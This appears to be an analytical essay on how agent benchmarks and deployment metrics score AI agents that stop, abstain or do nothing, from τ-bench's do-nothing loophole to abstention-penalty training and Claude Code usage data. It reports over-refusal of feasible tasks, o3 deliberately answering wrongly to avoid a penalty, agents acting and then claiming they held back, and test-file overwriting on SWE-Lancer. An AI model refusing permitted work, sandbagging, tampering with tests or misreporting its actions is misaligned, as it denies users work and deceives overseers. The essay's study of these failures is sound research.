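Princeton researchers now use only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks for their main results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the other 24 contain errors that Cuadron and colleagues identified in 2025. Scores on Princeton's leaderboard for this subset, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, range from 32.1% to 83.1%.

The stated reasons for dropping tasks are wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the policy, ambiguous requests, and dates that make the requested action impossible. None of these reasons applies to a task simply because its correct outcome is an unchanged database. If the customer asks for a forbidden refund and the answer key correctly lists refusal as the expected outcome, the task can stay.

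The do-nothing agent's score on the 26-task subset depends on how many of the 19 tasks it passed are still included. It would score 73% if all 19 remain and zero if none do. The leaderboard doesn't include a do-nothing agent, but the similar subset of 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues kept offers some indirect evidence. In 13 of those tasks, the simulated customer is instructed to push the agent to break the policy. Some of these may also call for a permitted change, but a plain refusal is probably the right outcome in others, so inaction probably still scores above zero. Running an empty program on the 26 tasks would give the actual score and take little effort.

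Zhu and colleagues propose a more general remedy, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They recommend that developers make expected answers too complex to guess and target states too complex to match with a trivial change. They also recommend publishing the scores of trivial agents next to those of real ones. In τ-bench, a refusal task could require the agent to state the fare rule that applies, so an empty reply would fail. The grader would also need a way to reject an agent that recites the whole policy.

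Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, included a result for anything like a trivial agent, which in this case was a search engine. The checklist can also miss problems, and it leaves more room for interpretation than running a do-nothing agent does. For example, the assessment of τ-bench lists no vulnerabilities in its implementation and records the empty targets only under the items on grading.

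The test also shows that the problem varies greatly between benchmarks. On BIRD, where agents write database queries, a do-nothing agent scores zero. On WebArena, which tests agents on simulated websites, it passes 4.4% of the tasks, because the language model that grades some answers accepts an empty reply when the correct answer is "N/A". The audit also found flaws unrelated to inaction. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the test files.

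### Whether an agent used the loophole

The do-nothing result proves that an agent could pass 19 airline tasks without doing anything, but not that any agent on the leaderboards did so. An agent that scored 38% might have looked up 19 bookings and correctly refused each request, or it might have made 19 difficult changes to reservations.

An auditor can distinguish these cases by reading the logs. On a refusal task, for example, the logs show whether the agent opened the booking and gave the customer a reason before stopping. Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting a suspicious behaviour separately for passed and failed tasks. If agents mostly fail the tasks where they stop without looking anything up, the stops are a weakness but don't inflate the score. If they pass many of these tasks, the score overstates what they can do.

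A log of an early stop doesn't show why the agent stopped, though the model's written reasoning sometimes indicates why. Kirgis and colleagues cite a log from a different evaluation in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and so should answer incorrectly. Comparable evidence on τ-bench would be an agent reasoning that an unchanged database would pass, though even this wouldn't show that training on the score had taught it to stop.

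### Question-answering scores that set abstentions apart

τ-bench rewards inaction by accident. Some tests of factual knowledge treat abstentions separately on purpose, to avoid rewarding guesses, and the effect on a model that rarely answers depends on the formula.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its "correct given attempted" measure is the same as accuracy among attempted tasks. Its F-score is the harmonic mean of that measure and the share of all questions answered correctly, so the F-score is high only if both are high.

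Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, publishes two measures for its Omniscience test. The index, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for each correct answer, deducts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. The hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including abstentions.

The table applies these formulas to two hypothetical models. One answers only 1% of the questions, all correctly. The other answers every question and gets 25% right, which is close to o4-mini's record on SimpleQA. The last two columns cover agents A and B from the hundred-task example, where B quits all 40 hard tasks.

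| Measure | Model that answers 1% | Model that answers everything | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions or tasks | 1% | 25% | 66% | 54% |
| Correct given attempted | 100% | 25% | 66% | 90% |
| F-score | 2% | 25% | 66% | 67.5% |
| Omniscience index | 1 | −50 | 32 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | 0% | 100% | 100% | 13% |

The model that answers almost no questions gets a perfect score on correct given attempted and on the hallucination rate. Its index is close to zero, which is still higher than that of any model that gives more wrong answers than right ones. Only the F-score shows that the model is nearly useless.

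The F-score can still reward giving up. B scores a point and a half higher than A despite completing 12 fewer tasks. With *c* correct answers from *a* attempts on *N* questions, the F-score is 2*c*/(*N* + *a*), so one more attempt raises the expected score only if its chance of success is above half the current F-score. For B, that threshold is about 34%, so attempting hard tasks with A's 30% chance of success would lower its expected score. The threshold can never exceed 50%, so the F-score always favours an attempt that is more likely than not to succeed. The Omniscience index has a fixed threshold of 50%.

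The hallucination rate can also make a very good model look bad. A model that answers every question and gets 95% right has a hallucination rate of 100%, because the rate covers only the questions it didn't get right, and it answered all of those wrongly instead of abstaining. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. The rate therefore needs to appear next to the share of questions the model got right.

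### Benchmarks that give justified stopping no credit

Many agent benchmarks have the opposite fault. They give an agent no credit for checking itself, and pausing to check can lower its score. In one of AgentBench's eight environments, the grader checks whether the agent has left a database table in the correct final state. As Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that verified the number first. On WebArena, an agent that spends extra turns on checking risks running out of steps and getting nothing. GAIA grades only the final answer.

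Kapoor and colleagues complain that abstaining and leaking a user's credit card both score zero. An agent that is unsure whether an action is safe therefore loses no points by going ahead. In the researchers' logs, some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card.

An abstention can count as a wrong answer. AssistantBench's instructions were to return a blank if the agent couldn't find the information, but the instructions in the software running the agents were to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models put their explanation for abstaining in the answer field, which lowered their accuracy and their precision, the share of submitted answers that are correct. Kirgis and colleagues also list refusals among the reasons scores can understate ability, since evaluators count both an open refusal and an unexplained stop as failures.

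These findings are consistent with the τ-bench result. Stopping scores zero on a task that requires a change, while a guess might score one. If the task requires no change, an agent that stops gets the point and one that mistakenly acts loses it. The overall incentive therefore depends on the mix of these tasks, and an unusually large share of τ-bench's airline tasks call for a refusal. On a benchmark where a do-nothing agent scores close to zero, selecting agents by score is more likely to favour guessing than giving up.

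### Safety scores and passive agents

An agent that does nothing gets a perfect safety score if the score counts only harmful actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* checks airline conversations for four kinds of violation: making unauthorised changes, charging or refunding the wrong amount, failing to verify a customer's identity, and letting a customer persuade the agent to depart from policy. An agent that never acts commits none of them. It would also look perfectly consistent across repeated runs and unaffected by how a request is worded.

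In practice, though, weak agents don't look safe. In the same study, the most capable models from each provider complied best with the rules. On Princeton's cleaned leaderboard, the most accurate agent has a compliance score of 0.98 and the least accurate 0.69. The weaker agents did act, but they made mistakes, most often in the amount of a charge or refund. A language model judged the violations, so the exact scores may be inaccurate, but the gap is large.

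Passivity is harder to rule out when two agents have similar success rates. Kirgis and colleagues measured how often simulated customers persuaded agents to grant credits, refunds or upgrades that the policy forbade. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar pass^5 scores. Gemini may have checked the policy and refused, or it may simply have done less. Neither measure distinguishes these explanations on a task where the right outcome is no change, because an agent that does nothing passes and doesn't violate the policy.

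Measuring how much permitted work still gets done, as well as safety, would expose an agent that is safe only because it is passive. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian report both for a safeguard that checks an agent's actions before they run. It blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, while 75% to 92% of the authorised scenarios remained usable. A safeguard that blocked everything would stop 100% of hazardous actions but leave none of the authorised scenarios usable.

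## Experiments on when agents stop

Researchers can give an agent one task it should finish and another it should drop, then count how often it wrongly quits and how often it wrongly continues. In most of this work, researchers observe when existing models stop, without modifying them. In two studies, researchers instead changed the reward a model received in training and measured how often it abstained.

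### How often agents decline feasible tasks

AgentAbstain, the benchmark of paired tasks, allows a direct estimate. Liu and colleagues built its 263 pairs in 42 simulated software environments, where agents send emails, edit files or look up records. One task in each pair is feasible. A script ran its reference solution before the task was added, and all but three of these feasible tasks were later passed by at least one of the 17 models. An agent that declines one is therefore probably giving up. The benchmark isn't perfect, since three annotators each rejected between 2% and 6% of a sample of 100 pairs.

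On average, the models passed 80.6% of the feasible tasks but only 59.1% of the tasks that called for abstention. To pass a feasible task, an agent had to take any required actions and reply as though it had done the job. The graders did not check the quality of the work.

These averages mix refusals with other failures. The share of feasible tasks that each model declined can be worked out from two statistics that Liu and colleagues take from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of tasks calling for abstention on which the agent abstains, and *F* the share of feasible tasks on which it abstains. Then

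*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A high *d′* means that the agent distinguishes the two kinds of task well, and a positive *c* means that it leans towards acting. Solving for the feasible tasks gives z(*F*) = −*c* − *d′*/2. GPT-5 has a *d′* of 1.39 and a *c* of 0.04, so z(*F*) is about −0.74 and *F* is about 23%.

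By this calculation, the 17 models declined between 6% and 24% of the feasible tasks, with an average of about 14%. The table shows five of the models. Its last column gives the benchmark's conditioned abstention rate, which counts only pairs in which the model passed the feasible task.

| Model | Passed feasible tasks | Declined feasible tasks (estimate) | Abstained correctly | Conditioned abstention rate |
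|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 6% | 44% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 6% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 9% | 61% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 19% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 23% | 70% | 67% |

Nearly all of GPT-5's failures on feasible tasks were refusals or requests for clarification. Kimi K2.5, by contrast, passed 64% of the feasible tasks, declined only about 12%, and failed the remaining quarter or so without declining. Some of those runs may have failed early, but the totals don't distinguish runs where the agent stopped from runs where it made a mistake.

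Results also depend on the software around the model. Kimi's pass rate on feasible tasks rose from 64% to 81% when Liu and colleagues moved it from one agent framework, OpenClaw, to OpenAI's. Claude Opus 4.7 was more cautious in OpenClaw than in Anthropic's framework. It passed 70% of the feasible tasks instead of 76%, and abstained correctly on 92% of the others instead of 79%. Results also vary by chance. Across three runs of the whole benchmark, Kimi's result changed at least once on 23% of the feasible tasks and 37% of the others.

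### Carrying on when they should stop

Models failed about 40% of the tasks that called for abstention. In 22% of all runs on these tasks, the agent delivered a result it should have withheld or took an action it should have avoided, including 2.6% in which it acted and then claimed to have held back. In another 18%, it avoided the critical action but never told the user that anything was wrong. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the user gets no information to act on. Counting it as a success would raise the best model's score on pairs from 59% to 75%, so part of the apparent tendency to carry on is a failure to report the problem.

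Agents often see evidence of a problem and continue anyway. Some tasks contain a problem that appears only once the agent is working, such as two records that contradict each other. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already seen the problem in a tool's output.

In *Agentic Abstention*, Luo, Wen and Wang measure how late agents stop. They assembled more than 28,000 tasks in online shopping, command-line work and question answering, some of them infeasible, and ran 13 agent systems on them. An abstention is timely if the agent stops as soon as it could know that the task is infeasible, and delayed if it first makes unnecessary tool calls. An agent fails if it hasn't abstained by the end of its turn budget. No group of models averaged above 40% for timely abstention in any of the three settings. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the strongest baseline abstained in time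 on 26.7% of the infeasible requests and late on most of the rest, reaching 83.2% by the tenth turn.

Models also rarely abstain when answering single questions. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 frontier models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The prompts offered one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", and set the penalty for a mistake at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, whereas always abstaining would score zero. The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 abstained more as the stakes rose, but still not enough.

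These results support the common view that agents carry on too long by default, but AgentAbstain contains equal numbers of tasks to finish and tasks to drop. An ordinary workload probably has far fewer tasks to drop. With the average error rates above, an agent would wrongly decline 14% of feasible tasks and wrongly carry on with 41% of the tasks it should drop. The two mistakes are equally common when about a quarter of tasks call for abstention. If only 5% do, a thousand tasks would produce about 133 unnecessary refusals and 20 failures to abstain, so giving up on feasible tasks could be the more frequent error in practice. The refusal rate could well be lower on everyday work, however, since many of the benchmark's feasible tasks involve conditions that encourage caution. Each failure to abstain may also do more harm than an unnecessary refusal.

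Newer models don't all move in the same direction. DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguishes feasible from infeasible tasks about as well as DeepSeek V3.2 does, but it leans more towards acting. It refuses an estimated 8% of feasible tasks, compared with 13% for V3.2. Liu and colleagues think training that rewards action would produce this difference, but that is a guess because they did not have two versions trained on different rewards to compare.

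### Conditioning on success hides refusals

The conditioned abstention rate is the probability that an agent abstains correctly on one task of a pair, given that it passed the feasible one:

conditioned abstention rate = pairs passed on both sides ÷ pairs passed on the feasible side.

Liu and colleagues count a pair of tasks only if the agent completes the feasible one. This is meant to separate restraint from general ability, since an agent that can't book a flight at all shouldn't earn credit for holding back from a bad booking. However, the rule also excludes pairs where the agent fails the feasible task by refusing it.

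GPT-5 has a conditioned rate of 100% on pairs where an essential tool breaks down. It passed the feasible task in about 62% of these pairs, and in each of those it also abstained correctly on the matching task. The rate excludes the other 38% of pairs, where GPT-5 failed the feasible task.

An agent could exploit this by refusing at random. Suppose it declines 90% of tasks without reading them and completes the rest perfectly. It would abstain on 90% of the tasks that call for abstaining, regardless of which feasible tasks it completed, so its conditioned rate would be 90%. That is higher than the 78% reached by Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 17 real models. But the random agent would pass both sides of only 9% of pairs, which is why the benchmark's main score counts every pair.

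All the main figures leave out a pair if either run ended without a usable response. This happened in 83 of roughly 8,900 runs: 77 hit the turn limit, four returned nothing and two ended in a policy refusal by the model's provider. A run that hits the turn limit has usually carried on too long, and a policy refusal on a feasible task is an abstention. Leaving these runs out can therefore hide either mistake.

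The effect here is small. When Liu and colleagues counted all 83 runs as failures, the ranking barely changed, although Claude Opus 4.7 overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.2% to 57.4%. GPT-4o, with 25 affected pairs, fell from 33.3% to 30.5%. The same rule could remove a much larger share of the refusals on a benchmark where providers block more requests.

### What agents do when offered a way out

If agents carry on because nobody told them they could stop, changing the prompt should help. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models in 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the agent's tools. The user's requests are harmless but leave out something important, and the simulator steers events towards trouble. One prompt didn't mention quitting, another allowed the agent to quit at any time, and a third required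 it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information.

Permission to quit alone raised the average safety score by only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, and quit rates ranged from under 1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 34% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The explicit instruction raised safety by 0.39 on average, and by 0.64 among the proprietary models. With that instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks and its safety score rose from 1.02 to 2.23. Llama 3.1 8B quit fewer than 1% of its tasks, and its score fell slightly.

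Bonagiri and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by only 0.03 on average, also on a scale from 0 to 3, and conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. Helpfulness fell by about 0.10 on average for the proprietary models, with a drop of 0.31 for GPT-4o, and rose slightly for the open models, which seldom quit.

The helpfulness score also reflects more than finished work. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 1.05 for helpfulness while quitting 72% of its tasks. If every task it quit had scored zero, its average could have been at most 0.84, even with the maximum score of 3 on the other 28%. The evaluator, another language model, must therefore have given points to some of the runs in which the agent quit. That may be fair if the agent did part of the job or asked a useful question first, but it means that a loss of 0.03 points is weak evidence of how many tasks went unfinished.

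Because every scenario was underspecified and risky, many of the quits were probably warranted. The experiment shows that a few sentences in a prompt can take an agent from quitting almost none of its tasks to quitting most of them. It doesn't measure how often the same sentences would make the agent quit ordinary, safe tasks.

Luo and colleagues used more detailed advice. Their method, CONVOLVE, first runs an agent on a few tasks. A model then looks through the complete records for evidence that should have prompted the agent to stop, and condenses the lessons into a short playbook. The agent receives the playbook in its instructions, with no change to the model itself. With lessons from 20 runs, timely abstention in WebShop rose from 26.7% to 57.4%, and abstention by the tenth turn rose from 83.2% to 100%.

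An agent that abandoned every purchase would also reach 100%, so interpreting the gain requires knowing the effect on solvable requests. In the same study, wrongful abstentions on solvable web and command-line tasks accumulated as agents took more turns. A larger turn budget gives an agent more chances both to recognise an impossible task and to abandon a possible one.

### Less reasoning on the hardest puzzles

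The best-known claim that models give up as tasks get harder comes from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but they began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed to zero, although they had plenty of their token budget left.

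Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that much of the apparent early failure in Apple's puzzle tests came from the tests themselves. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 and 15 disks need 32,767. The test required models to write out every move. Models sometimes described the pattern and said they would stop there to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, models could solve the 15-disk puzzle. He also pointed out that another puzzle, about pairs of people crossing a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Apple's graders had counted failures on those impossible versions against the models, even though stopping was the right result.

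Neither objection explains every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the river puzzle with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in short stages to make answer length matter less. The models still failed at around eight disks, but they solved solvable river puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

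So the fall in reasoning effort is evidence that models behave differently near the limit of their ability, but its cause is uncertain. A model might have stopped because it had found the pattern, because it could not make progress, or because training had favoured shorter answers. Those models are also more than a year old, but SkillHorizon shows that newer agents, too, often end large tasks with most of their tool calls unused. Researchers did not vary the reward in either case, so neither result shows that a metric taught the models to stop.

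### Training a model with points for abstaining

Mohamadi and colleagues varied the reward across six training runs of the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles. In each puzzle, five to seven islanders make statements about one another, and the model has to work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy and the rest hard, based on their logical complexity. The model got 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost λ points for a wrong answer. The researchers prompted it to say "I don't know" if it lacked confidence. Only λ changed between runs, except that the run without a penalty also used some adjusted settings.

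The table shows four of the six runs and the threshold λ/(1 + λ) that each penalty sets. Figures are approximate where the paper gives ranges.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 85% | about 15% | almost none |
| 1 | 0.50 | 77.5% | about 3% | 19.5% |
| 10 | 0.91 | just under 60% | under 1% | about 40% |
| 20 | 0.95 | none | none | all |

The model learned to abstain because of the score. A penalty of 1 removed most of the errors but also reduced correct answers by about 7.5 points.

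The model abstained mostly on hard puzzles. With a penalty of 1, it declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. These shares are rough, since they imply an overall rate closer to 27% than 19.5%. With a penalty of 10, it declined more than 95% of the hard puzzles and about 10% of the easy ones. A table of results by difficulty would show that the model had almost stopped attempting hard puzzles, even though its accuracy on the puzzles it attempted was above 99%.

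Many of the declined puzzles were solvable. The model trained without a penalty got at most about 20% of the hard puzzles wrong and almost never abstained, so it solved around 80% of them. If its average chance of success was 80%, it could have had a less than even chance on at most 40% of the hard puzzles, because a larger share would pull the average below 80%. Yet the model trained with a penalty of 1 declined 60%. The other model therefore had at least an even chance of solving a third or more of the hard puzzles that this model declined. The penalised model may not have learned to solve those puzzles as well, but in that case the reward still led it to solve fewer of them.

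Repeating the questions supports the same conclusion. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each puzzle to the model trained with a penalty of 1 until it answered, up to 64 times. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Of the puzzles the model answered only after first abstaining, it got about four in five right. Errors also rose but stayed below 8%. The model overtook the one trained without a penalty after only four tries.

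The researchers present this as a benefit because an abstention can trigger another attempt or pass the question to a less cautious model. That works if someone asks again, but a user who takes the first "I don't know" as final misses an answer the model could often have given.

### When abstention spreads too far

With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on about 90% of puzzles around the 80th training step, including most of the easy ones. By step 300, it was answering most easy puzzles again.

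Training with a penalty of 20 led the model to abstain on every puzzle, which was more than the score justified, even with its demanding threshold of 0.95. Mohamadi and colleagues also scored each trained model under the other penalties. Under the penalty of 20, the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while a model that always abstains averages zero. A model of the same size could therefore have answered more than half the puzzles and scored much better.

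The cause may lie in early training, when about 40% of the model's answers ran past the 4,096-token limit. The reward deducted 1.5λ for each of those, which is 30 points at λ = 20, while a correct answer earned one point. Even if every other answer had been right, the model would have averaged about −11 points, so abstaining was much better until it learned to write shorter answers. By then it may have been stuck abstaining, because the training method compares several responses to the same puzzle and reinforces the better ones. If all of them say "I don't know", they earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits both the collapse at λ = 20 and the near-collapse at λ = 10.

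*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another way that training led to excessive abstention. The researchers wanted one model that could adapt to any confidence threshold *t*. In their first attempt, they gave each training problem a random threshold between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and deducted *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The model, Qwen3-4B, learned to refuse more often, but the threshold had almost no effect on its behavior. It refused too much even at *t* = 0, where a refusal can't improve the score. At that threshold, it was often less accurate than the same model trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

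Wu and colleagues blame a noisy training signal. The size of the penalty gives a more specific reason why the noise would favour refusal. The penalty reaches 99 points at *t* = 0.99, and its average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is infinite. A training run samples a limited number of thresholds, so its average penalty is finite, but a few extreme cases dominate it. A model that doesn't distinguish between thresholds faces that average on every problem and does best by refusing nearly everything. Moon's tests of untrained models suggest that this insensitivity is common.

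### Scoring confidence without paying for refusals

Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by taking the decision to abstain away from the model. In their second method, the model always works out an answer and states its confidence *p* that the answer is correct. Software then withholds the answer if *p* is below the user's threshold. The reward, obtained by averaging the earlier one over all thresholds after rescaling its points, is

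2*p* − *p*² if the answer is correct, and −*p*² if it is wrong.

If the model states confidence *p* and its true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *p*². This is highest when *p* = *q*, where it equals *q*², so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. A problem that the model has a 30% chance of solving is worth 0.09 points on average, and improving that chance to 50% would raise the value to 0.25. A model that doesn't try and reports zero confidence gets nothing, so it never gains by giving up under this reward.

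The model showed no sign of the loss of ability that the first method caused. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very difficult mathematics problems, it answered 39.5% correctly, compared with 36.1% for the same model trained on an ordinary reward. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it answered 75.5% correctly, compared with 70.5%. These differences are too small to prove an improvement on so few problems.

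The confidence scores were also informative. With a threshold of 0.5, the software either released a correct answer or withheld a wrong one on 78% of the BeyondAIME problems. The figure was 39% with the model trained on the ordinary reward, whose confidence scores were usually too high to trigger an abstention.

Wu and colleagues also checked how often the withheld answers were correct, which they could do because the model produces an answer even when it declines a problem. At a threshold of 0.3, fewer than 30% of the withheld answers should be correct. A higher share would mean that the model declined problems it should have attempted. The trained model came close to meeting this standard at every threshold. Several frontier models without this training failed it at low thresholds, so their low confidence scores were sometimes too low.

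An agent could not use this method without changes. On a mathematics problem, the model can finish its answer before the software decides whether to show it. An agent that sends payments or deletes files has to decide whether to proceed before it acts, and one that spends hours on a task may need to decide before it has a result to be confident about.

### From these rewards to agent metrics

Both training studies used small models, and each task was a single question with a checkable answer. They show that a reward can teach a model to abstain on problems it had a good chance of solving, and can lead it to abstain more than the reward warrants. Neither study trained an agent on first-attempt success or redirect counts and then measured how often it gave up, and the studies of untrained agents did not vary a training reward. The argument that those two metrics cause agents to give up therefore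 still depends on the scoring arithmetic.

The redirect count most closely resembles the heaviest penalties. In the logic puzzles, the model preferred to refuse only when the penalty was large, and it could still earn points by answering. Training on redirects alone would encourage refusal more strongly, because refusing every task gives the best possible count from the start. First-attempt success measured over all assigned tasks is more like the run with no penalty, in which the model almost never abstained. If abstentions are excluded, the metric becomes accuracy on attempted tasks, and neither study trained on such a metric.

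Developers are unlikely to train on redirects alone. If they also give credit for finished work, the result will depend on how they weight the two and on how the agent behaves at the start of training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen quitting only if the agent sometimes quits, and the 17 models in AgentAbstain already declined about one feasible task in seven.

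## What usage data from deployed coding agents show

Companies that run coding agents can count how often users step in and how many sessions succeed, across far more work than any experiment covers. However, users decide which tasks to assign and when to complain, so these figures can change even if the agent stays the same. Anthropic has published several such figures for Claude Code, its coding agent.

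### Fewer interventions and more success at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how the company's staff used Claude Code from August to December 2025. The success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude sorted the sessions into four categories of complexity and judged whether each succeeded.

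The success rate covers only the hardest category, while the intervention count appears to be an average over all sessions, so the count could have fallen because staff ran a larger share of easy ones. If an easy session needs 2 interventions and a hard one needs 8, cutting the share of hard sessions from 57% to 22% would lower the average from 5.4 to 3.3 with no change in the agent. The post also doesn't define an intervention, so it is unclear whether answering a question from Claude counts as one.

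In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude had fallen steadily for a year, even on the most complex and open-ended tasks. It gave no numbers for that rate. It did report that 76% of sessions on open-ended tasks succeeded in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These are tasks where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like.

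### Why quitting should fail the success test

Quitting early lowers the redirect count, but it should not raise Anthropic's success rate. A second Claude model judges a session successful only if the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. An abandoned session needs no corrections, but it leaves the tasks unfinished.

With a success rate of 76%, the agent can have given up in at most 24% of open-ended sessions, compared with up to 74% six months earlier, when the success rate was 26%. An increase in giving up therefore can't explain the rise in the success rate, as long as the judge is accurate and abandoned sessions stay in the open-ended tier.

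The falling rate of corrections doesn't independently confirm the rising success rate, because the judge counts a task as a success only if it needed no corrections. Suppose the agent finished 80% of its open-ended tasks in both months, but the share of finished tasks that needed a correction fell from 67.5% to 5%. The success rate would rise from 26% to 76%. It would rise by the same amount if 5% of finished tasks needed a correction in both months and the share of tasks the agent finished rose from 27% to 80%. Both would be real improvements, but the agent would finish more tasks only in the second case.

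### What the four tiers leave open

Anthropic reports success rates separately for trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended tasks. Staff could raise an overall average by assigning more trivial work, but this wouldn't raise the rate for open-ended tasks.

Tasks can still become easier within a tier. Suppose the open-ended tier contains two kinds of task, one with a 90% success rate and one with 10%. If the agent never improved, the easier kind would have to grow from 20% to 82.5% of the tier to raise the overall success rate from 26% to 76%. A shift that large in six months seems unlikely, especially since models also improved on fixed tests. Anthropic reports that the software tasks its models could complete grew in a year from ones that take a person about an hour and a half to ones that take 12 hours. But a smaller shift could explain part of the rise. If the easier kind grew from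 20% to 50% of the tier, that alone would add 24 points to the success rate.

Data from the public give some idea of how quickly workloads change. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. If debugging takes more back-and-forth than other work, this shift alone would reduce redirects. The estimated value of the average session, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by 27%. That is some evidence against a general move to easier tasks, although a model made the estimates and an expensive task isn't necessarily a hard one.

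The way Claude assigns sessions to tiers could also distort the rates. If it reads the whole session, the agent's behaviour can affect the tier. An investigation that lasts two hours looks open-ended, but the same request may look routine if the agent drops it after two minutes. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 open-ended tasks and quits the rest, and Claude classifies 30 of the abandoned ones as routine. The open-ended success rate would then be 50 out of 70, or 71%, instead of 50%. Adding those 30 failures to a routine tier of 1,000 tasks with 900 successes would only lower that tier's rate from 90% to about 87%. Separate tiers don't by themselves prevent this, though Anthropic has published nothing to suggest that it happened.

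The judge can also be wrong, and the result depends heavily on the standard it uses. In the public data, Anthropic used one classifier to judge whether a session succeeded and others to look for hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved code change or explicit confirmation from the user. Among users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task, 91% to 92% of sessions were at least partly successful, but only 28% to 33% were full successes with hard evidence. The gap includes partial successes and useful work that leaves no such evidence, such as a good explanation, so it isn't an error rate. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on "the majority of sessions", which could still leave many disagreements.

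### Better agents, easier tasks and users who stop asking

Engineers may also stop giving Claude the kinds of tasks it tends to fail. This would raise the success rate, as assigning easier tasks does, but some work would go back to people or not get done.

The table shows what each explanation would do to the figures if nothing else changed.

| What changed | Redirects per session | Success in the open-ended tier | Open-ended tasks completed |
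|---|---|---|---|
| The agent got better | Fall | Rises | Rise |
| Users assigned the same number of tasks, but easier ones | Fall | Rises | Rise |
| Users stopped assigning tasks that tend to fail | Fall | Rises | Stay about the same |
| The agent gave up more often | Fall | Falls | Fall |

Success rates can distinguish the last row from the others but can't distinguish among the first three. The number of completed tasks would help identify users who have stopped asking, but Anthropic doesn't publish it by tier.

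Anthropic's staff don't seem to have given Claude less work overall. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. The amount of merged code could also grow even if engineers kept certain difficult jobs for themselves.

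### Who interrupts, and why

Not every redirect marks an error, which makes a falling redirect count harder to interpret. In Anthropic's February data, people with around 10 sessions of Claude Code experience interrupted 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

New users more often approve each action before Claude takes it, so they have less need to interrupt. They let Claude act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, which rises to more than 40% by the time they've had 750 sessions. Experienced users may also take on harder work.

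The interrupt rate therefore depends on who is using the product. If new and experienced users each account for half of all turns, the rate is 7%. If the number of turns then doubles and all the added turns come from new users, the rate falls to 6% even though the agent hasn't changed. Growth on that scale is realistic, since Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

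Many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. In 19%, they had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements.

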